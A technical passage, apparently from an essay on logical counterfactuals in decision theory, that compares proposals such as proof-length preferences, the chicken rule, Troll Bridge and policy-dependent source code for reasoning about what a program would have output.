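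Not every substitute works. A Zeus machine would take a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could solve the validity problem by listing every valid sentence. But it could also solve pairs of problems where neither is reducible to the other, so a theory of what Zeus machines could do would not be a theory of reducibility.

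We could try to treat a false sum as Jenny treats an impossible algorithm, by giving calculators an oracle, a device that answers every question about addition correctly except that it returns 7345 for 6288 + 1048. A calculator that sends the oracle both numbers will show 7345, but one that uses it only to add single digits will show 7336. When an oracle is truthful, all correct programs for the same problem agree, so we don't need to know which one a machine runs. With a false oracle they may disagree, and Jenny's ordering doesn't determine which to follow.

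### Supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7345

We can now try Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's procedure on the sum itself. If we hold all eight axioms of Robinson arithmetic fixed, we get 0 = 9, so we have to hold less. Giving up one axiom is enough, and there are four that will do:

- Without Q1, different numbers can have the same successor. We can let the numbers run from 0 to 7344 and then return to 7336.
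- Without Q2, 0 can be a successor, and we can use arithmetic modulo 9.
- Without Q4, adding 0 can change a number. We can make every sum 9 higher than usual, like the faulty line s := a + b + 9 in the adding program.
- Without Q5, sums need not go up in step with their terms. We can change this one sum and leave all the others alone.

In each case the other seven axioms hold if we adjust multiplication and "at most" to fit the new sums. Even the last change, which looks the most contained, requires such adjustments. Since 6288 is 6 × 1048, Q7 makes 7 × 1048 equal to 6288 + 1048, which is now 7345, and 8 × 1048 becomes 8393 instead of 8384. By Q8, 1048 is no longer "at most" 7336, because no number added to it now gives 7336.

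What the Tokyo calculator shows depends on the arithmetic and on what we hold fixed about the calculator. We could hold fixed that its display shows the sum, or we could hold fixed its method, which we can take to be adding digit by digit and carrying. For example, 8 + 8 is 16, so it writes 6 and carries 1.

| Axiom given up | If the display shows the sum | If it adds digit by digit |
|---|---|---|
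| Q1 | 7336 and 7345 are the same number | 7336 |
| Q2 | 7336 and 7345 are the same number | no definite answer |
| Q4 | 7345 | 27,325 |
| Q5 | 7345 | 7336 |

Without Q1, sums of single digits stay the same, so the calculator still writes 7336. Modulo 9, the first sum is both 16 and 7, so we can't tell whether to carry. Without Q4, 8 + 8 is 25, so the calculator writes 5 and carries 2. Every later sum is also 9 too high, including those that add a carry, so the final result differs from the supposed one. A calculator that starts at 6288 and counts up 1048 times would still show 7336 in the last two rows, because it never uses addition.

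Holding as much fixed as possible doesn't single out a row, because all four keep seven axioms. If we count altered sums instead, the last row has the fewest, with only one. But that change breaks the law that the order of the terms doesn't matter, since 1048 + 6288 is still 7336, and someone who typed the numbers into the Tokyo calculator in that order would see 7336 even if the display showed the sum. We could restore the law by changing that sum too. Raising every sum by 9 also keeps the law, but it changes every sum. The choice is like the one in the table modulo 7, where we could alter a single entry or keep the rule and alter nearly everything.

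Baron and colleagues would also let us drop the Tokyo calculator's connection to the sum altogether, as they dropped gravity's. That works if we want to know what a clerk in Paris would write down, because only the Paris display matters and Tokyo's can go on showing 7336. But if we want to know whether the two displays would match, Tokyo's connection to the sum matters too. Keeping it gives 7345 in Tokyo, but only by assuming the match we were asking about.

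The procedure helps to state this kind of disagreement. Someone who expects 7345 in Tokyo keeps the connection between display and sum, while someone who expects 7336 keeps the way the machine handles digits, and each can say what the other gives up. Baron and colleagues say the choice between them depends on our interests. Our interests are clear enough in the cicada case, because we already have an explanation and want to preserve it. An FDT agent has to change all and only the things that depend on her procedure's output, so she wants to know whether another program would have changed with hers. Her interest in getting the right answer doesn't tell her which facts to keep.

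## Limiting what is derived, or giving up the supposition

Baron and colleagues adjust arithmetic to fit the supposition. We could instead keep every axiom and restrict what a reasoner derives from them. Even Robinson arithmetic proves the output of any program that halts, so supposing a different output always leads to a contradiction, but the contradiction is harmless if the reasoner never derives it. Several proposals are meant to prevent the reasoner from deriving it. Others drop the supposition that the same program returned something else.

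### Contradictions that take too long to reach

Some numbers are far larger than anything we could count to. Parikh (1971), in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, opens with the example of 67 to the power of 257^729. He built a theory around this idea, which Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, describes. It adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) a predicate F, where F(x) means "x is a feasible number", and axioms that include

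$$F(0),\qquad F(x)\to F(x+1),\qquad \neg F(\theta)$$

Here θ is an expression for some enormous number. The theory is inconsistent, because F(0) implies F(1), F(1) implies F(2), and so on up to F(θ). But this proof takes θ steps. Induction would prove F(θ) immediately, so Parikh forbids induction on statements that contain F.

There are still shortcuts. Call x a *safe step* if adding x to any feasible number gives a feasible number. By the second axiom, 1 is a safe step. If x is a safe step, then so is 2x, since we can add x twice. After 100 doublings, $2^{100}$ is a safe step, and adding it to 0 shows that $2^{100}$ is feasible. A θ of $2^{100}$ would therefore be much too small.

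Parikh proved that no shortcut is good enough if θ is large enough. Suppose a proof in his theory is sufficiently short compared with θ, and its conclusion doesn't mention F. Then PA already proves that conclusion without the new axioms. Buss notes that θ has to be superexponentially larger than the proof. Silver (1998), in *unsurveyability*, quotes an estimate by Vladimir Sazonov that the shortest contradiction in theories of this kind is longer than about $2^{1000}$. (In an earlier paper, Sazonov (1995) had found Parikh's version not completely adequate as an account of feasibility.)

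We could treat a false output in the same way and stop before the contradiction, but this is safe only while it is hard to prove that the output is false. If PA together with "this program returns 12" yields a contradiction in n steps, then PA alone refutes the claim in roughly n steps, since those steps are a proof by contradiction.

When a recomputation takes only a few steps, the truth is easy to prove. If we suppose that a correct program for finding factors reported none for 8,633, multiplying 89 by 97 refutes this in one step, however long the program takes. This short proof exists whether or not anyone carries out the multiplication. In the three-version game, deriving the contradiction never takes more than a few sums.

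More importantly for decisions, Parikh's theorem shows how an inconsistent theory can be harmless but gives us no way to learn anything from the false assumption. According to *Cycling in proofs and feasibility* (Carbone, 2000), sufficiently short proofs in the theory prove only true statements of arithmetic. An agent who supposes a different output wants to derive something new, such as "the second program returns 'cooperate'". That is a false statement of ordinary arithmetic, so no sufficiently short proof can derive it.

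### Preferring the shortest proof

If PA refutes φ, then it proves both "if φ, then ψ" and "if φ, then not ψ", but one may have a much shorter proof. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. He deliberately left "much shorter" and "legitimate" informal, and offered the conjecture as a sufficient condition, not a definition. Most people at the workshop thought it was obviously wrong until they looked for counterexamples and found no good ones, after which they called it the "trolljecture".

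The conjecture works well for identical twins. Suppose both run a long program that returns "defect". We can prove "if my program returns 'cooperate', so does my twin's" in a few lines, because the programs are the same. To prove "if my program returns 'cooperate', my twin's returns 'defect'", we would normally have to run the program, which takes much longer. So, under the conjecture, if one twin had cooperated, the other would have too.

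A faster program for the same function changes this. We can prove that the fast program returns "defect" by running it, without using the supposition. To prove that it would have returned "cooperate", we have to show that the two programs compute the same function, or else refute the supposition first. In the three-version game, running the second version takes about as much work as showing that its rule matches the first version's, so neither proof is much shorter and we get no verdict. As recomputation takes less work, the comparison increasingly favours the true output.

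The first published counterexample has a different source. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent A in a small world U:

```
U:  if A returns 1:
        if PA is consistent:  pay 10
        otherwise:            pay 0
    otherwise:                pay 5

A:  if PA proves "if A returns 1, U pays 10":  return 1
    otherwise:                                 return 2
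```

The agent returns 2 and gets 5. We would naturally say that it would have got 10 if it had returned 1, since PA is consistent. Yet PA proves "if A returns 1, U pays 0".

Working inside PA, suppose A returns 1 and U does not pay 0. Then PA is consistent. A returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if A returns 1, U pays 10". A successful search is a finished computation, so PA also proves that A returns 1. PA therefore proves that A returns 1 and U pays 10, which happens only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which is a contradiction.

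PA can't prove the opposite claim, that U would not pay 0, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, so the agent would return 1 and get 0. The implication that U would pay 0 does have a short proof, so the conjecture implies a payoff of 0. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had acted differently, which is hard to believe.

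The explanation given with the counterexample is that the error comes from reasoning from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. That inference is logically valid, but an intervention in Pearl's sense would cut the link from the search to the action, and the conjecture leaves that link in place.

If we limit the agent's search to proofs of length n, PA proves both implications. The length of the proof that U returns 0 grows only with the logarithm of n. The proof that U returns 10 is longer than n. One way to get it is to run the agent, see that it returns 2, and conclude that anything follows from supposing it returns 1. In this case recomputation leads to the payoff we expected, but only by refuting the supposition.

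*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding "PA is consistent" to the assumptions. The assumptions now contradict "A returns 1". But "U pays 10" follows from them in a few lines, while "U pays 0" still requires Gödel's theorem. Each statement gets a score that is close to 1 if its shortest proof is much shorter than that of its negation. This handles the counterexample, but a later update to the post reports another one that defeats the repaired version.

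The scores are also of little use when a contradiction has a short derivation. If we can derive one in ten lines, we can prove any statement and its negation in only slightly more, so no score gets very near 0 or 1. According to the post, this is partly an advantage. A mathematician could say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long, but not about what would follow from a falsehood that we can refute in a few lines. But mathematicians worked sensibly with early set theory before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in it, and the scores don't explain how.

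*Counterfactual Induction* builds these ideas into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible suppositions, but these still depend on proof length, so they may not be the right ones.

### Removing the steps that lead back

We could delete some of the longer proof's steps instead of ignoring the proof. One unfinished proposal uses a *proposition graph*, with a node for every grammatical statement, whether true or false. A line joins two statements if one rule of inference turns the first into the second. Every rule replaces a statement with an equivalent one, so the lines work in both directions. A proof of a statement is a path to it from a node that stands for "true".

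To find out whether a statement e would hold under some supposition, we choose a minimal set C of other statements that every path from "true" to e must pass through. We then delete every step that leads into a member of C, or into its negation, from statements that we can prove without C. Next, we declare each member of C true or false, as the supposition requires, by joining it or its negation directly to "true". A *K-proof* is a path through the altered graph, where K is the set of statements we have declared true in this way. If these declarations lead to e and not to a contradiction, then e would have held.

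Suppose that e is "the total is 7336" and that only two routes lead to it, one through "6288 + 1048 = 7336" and the other through "1048 + 6288 = 7336". If C contained just one of these equations, the other route would still lead to e, so C has to contain both. If we then declared one equation true and the other false, we could derive both e and its negation, because the steps work in both directions, and we would get no verdict. If we declared both equations false, we would get the consistent result that the total is not 7336. This is like overwriting both s and t in the adding program.

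A real graph has many more routes. Any proof that goes through a statement could go through its double negation instead, so C has to include all such variants. We can also choose where to cut: changing statements close to e affects little besides the total, while changing statements close to the axioms alters the rules of addition and many other sums. A calculator in Tokyo would still show 7336 unless the proof of that answer passed through C.

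The proposal has no rule for turning a single supposed statement into a set C and a list of declarations. It leaves open whether further restrictions would always lead to the same answer. Without such restrictions, a person can choose the cut according to whether they want Tokyo to change.

### Agents that can't prove what they will do

We could also design the agent so that it can't prove what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches PA for proofs of the form "if I return this action, I get that outcome". It starts with the best outcome and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the twin dilemma, it finds no proof that either action brings 3, but it does find a proof that cooperating brings 2, so it cooperates.

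Nobody has to tell this agent which programs in its world are copies of its own. If PA proves that another program returns the same output, the search takes that into account, even if that program uses a different method. This is an advantage over theories that need someone to draw a graph.

However, as we saw with the program that always returns Low, if PA can prove that a program won't take an action, it also proves false-sounding implications about that action. Such a proof can also be self-fulfilling. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from a malicious program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid.

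Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10. Let S be the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. The malicious program gives the agent a proof of S if one exists. If the agent receives that proof, it takes the $5. S is then true, because the agent gets $5 and the claim about the $10 is vacuously true when the agent doesn't take the $10. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if S is provable, S is true". *Löb's theorem* states that whenever PA proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement. So PA proves S, and the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10 after checking a proof with no mistakes in it.

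*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* explains a way Vladimir Nesov found to block such proofs. Before the agent compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. This is usually called the *chicken rule*, because the agent is "playing chicken with the universe".

With the rule in place, the agent gets its $10. If PA proved S, it could also prove, from S and the fact that taking the $10 brings 10, that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So as long as PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove S.

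The post applies the rule to Newcomb's problem with a world program that runs the agent's code twice, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice. PA proves from the world program alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. It can't prove any other payoff for either action, because two different payoffs for the same action would together prove that the agent doesn't take that action. So the agent takes one box. The prediction changes along with the choice because both come from the same code.

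PA proves the output of every ordinary program that halts, but that result doesn't apply to this agent. The agent uses an oracle to determine whether a proof exists, and a proof in PA can't trace the oracle's work as it can trace a normal run. An agent without an oracle has to limit the length of its search, so a proof of what it will do may exist beyond the limit.

An outside observer with a stronger theory or more time can still work out what the agent will do, but she can't safely tell the agent. If the agent accepted "you will defect" as an axiom, it could prove that it won't cooperate, so it would cooperate and make her prediction wrong.

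In *Troll Bridge*, the chicken rule itself causes the problem. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay, which is worth 0. If it crosses for a foolish reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of 0, and it stays if it assigns staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if there is a tie. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as foolish.

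Let T be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose T is provable and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of T, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule rather than for the payoff, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. This shows that T is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem T is provable. So the agent stays, although it could have crossed safely if it had thought crossing worthwhile.

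The agent isn't weighing a risk. The result would be the same if the explosion cost only 0.000001, because the agent is certain that it would happen. An agent that learns by logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. (A learner that never reasons about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.)

In the discussion of the post, one reader defends the agent's reasoning in another version, where the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is good and the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent. To prove that crossing is good, the agent would have to prove PA consistent, which it could do only if PA were inconsistent. So it had better not cross. The reply compares this to chess, where we can't reject a move on the grounds that only a mad player would make it, since we have to work out where the move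 leads before we can call it mad. This seems right as a rule for considering alternatives, but no one has turned it into a procedure the agent could follow.

The post credits these results to Sam Eisenstat and says the problem was originally used to argue against proof-length counterfactuals. Designers face a difficulty whether or not they include the chicken rule, because an agent without it may accept a proof like that of S, and an agent with it may accept one like that of T.

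### Letting go of the supposition

Jessica Taylor thinks we should stop looking for a theory of impossible suppositions. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes action X although it felt free to take Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. A situation in which A returns Y on the same input is incoherent. Taylor offers two ways to describe the robot's choice without supposing such a situation.

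#### Material conditionals

On the view that Taylor calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider *material conditionals* such as "if I take Y, I get 10", which are true whenever the first part is false. It can choose the action with the best payoff that it can prove in this way, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does.

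Once someone computes what the robot does, every conditional about the action it doesn't take becomes vacuously true. A faster computer might compute this before the robot has decided. Taylor sees this dependence on what has been computed as the main drawback, since two agents who know different things will judge the same choice differently, and neither can easily tell whether the other chose well. She also acknowledges that the approach allows self-fulfilling proofs like that of S. It therefore probably needs the chicken rule, which does badly in Troll Bridge.

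Abram Demski objects to reasoning from material conditionals. Suppose an agent is planning how to respond to bad news, which has a probability of 1/2, and thinks there is a 1/10 chance that it would respond by dancing. "If the news is bad, I dance" is true whenever the news is good, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If the agent assumes this statement, the probability of bad news falls to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. If it instead assumes "if the news is bad, I don't dance", the probability is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. Planning to dance therefore seems to make bad news much less likely, only because the agent rarely dances.

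Taylor replies that the agent should choose its response after it hears the news, when the probability of bad news is already 1. Demski agrees that this avoids the problem, but still takes the example as a sign that something is wrong with the conditionals. Demski would rather use conditional probabilities, and treat them as basic instead of calculating them by division. Demski claims that an agent could then reject the reasoning in Troll Bridge without falling for proofs like that of S.

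#### Source code that depends on the policy

Taylor came to prefer another approach. A *policy* maps each possible history of observations to an action. The same source code can't produce two policies. So if the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different source code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. The question "What if I had seen A and taken Y?" contains a mistake, and we don't need an impossible world to answer it.

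This resembles Kocurek's possible reading of "if the agent's algorithm returned something else". A predictor who runs the robot's code would have run B and got Y, so her recomputation agrees with the robot's action. Independently built programs with no common source would not change with the robot's code. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* makes a similar proposal. It objects that functional decision theory still assumes that f(x) is b when f(x) is really a, and proposes changing the agent's past self instead, along with the predictor who studied that self.

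Demski doubts that this removes the difficulty. Supposing that the robot's code is B may conflict with what we know about how programmers wrote A. Taylor accepts that we would have to change the past. The programmers would have written B, so something about them must have been different, and if we keep tracing the differences back, we eventually reach different starting conditions, random events or laws of physics. She thinks these changes are consistent, unlike a world in which A returns Y.

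However, the changes could be large. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which always gives a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5, and has learned to go left. To consider going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. Demski worries that the most probable world with such code might be one where this choice is very unusual and right probably gives 100. The agent would then go right because of a reward unrelated to its actual situation.

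Taylor answers that keeping the source code fixed is stranger. If we know that an agent maximises its payoff and we suppose that it goes right, we can suppose that right has the highest payoff, that the agent maximises something else, or that it doesn't maximise anything. Anyone who keeps the source code fixed has to suppose that right has the highest payoff, even though left obviously has a higher one. Taylor finds it much easier to believe that the agent is not quite what we thought.

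Demski still wasn't satisfied, and imagined agents programmed to go right, after at least N turns, if they have gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these agents live in worlds with much higher rewards than ours, then by about N = 10 the real agent will find one worth copying. It then goes right whenever it has gone left more than 90% of the time, so it never settles on the better choice. Demski admitted that this was speculative, and after further discussion found Taylor's approach more plausible, though still likely to run into this problem.

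One reader suggested making the smallest possible change, which is to replace A with code that differs only in returning Y in this situation. This limits how different the world has to be, but as Taylor points out, something in the process that produced the code must also have been different. She concedes elsewhere that a troll could punish an agent for imagining code with such special cases. She thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary, because an agent that proves that A returns X learns nothing about what would happen if it had other code.

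#### Deleting conflicting facts first

Another participant proposed a more general remedy. Suppose we know that a vase broke and the floor got wet, and we want to know whether the floor would have been dry if the vase had not broken. We could add "the vase did not break" to everything we know and look for a way of reasoning that tolerates the contradiction. Or we could first delete "the vase broke", along with anything that implies it, and then reason as usual. Pearl's interventions take the second approach.

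We usually have several ways to delete enough, and they can lead to different answers. The participant who proposed this sees the choice as freedom for the machine's designer. That is fair if the designer knows what the machine is for, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether another program's output would have changed.

A sum is also harder to delete from a list of facts than the statement that a vase is broken. If we remove "6288 + 1048 = 7336", a reasoner who can add will derive it again unless we also remove some of the rules of addition or stop the reasoner from using them. For a robot's output, we could instead delete the fact that its source code is A, which leads back to Taylor's approach.

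### The program, the mathematics and the reasoner

The table compares what happens to the program we are asking about, the mathematics we use and the reasoner who uses it.

| Proposal | Program | Mathematics | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the contradiction | unchanged | unchanged | has to stop early |
| Prefer the shortest proof | unchanged | unchanged | has to disregard longer proofs |
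| Proposition graph | unchanged | loses selected steps | can use every step that is left |
| Chicken rule | has to include the rule | unchanged | can't prove its own action |
| Material conditionals | unchanged | unchanged | must not yet know the action |
| Policy-dependent source code | replaced | unchanged | keeps its full powers |
| Delete facts first | unknown, if we delete the source code | weaker, if we delete axioms | can use every fact that is left |

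Anyone who knows a program and its input, accepts ordinary arithmetic and can follow every proof will derive the true output, so no proposal keeps all three of these conditions intact.

How much a limit on proofs takes away depends on who is reasoning. An agent that is still deciding doesn't know what it will do, so the limit may remove little that it could have used. Someone who reviews the decision afterwards may have the record of the run and plenty of time to check it. The supposition "this program returned something else" contradicts that record, so she has to ask about a different program or use a different arithmetic.
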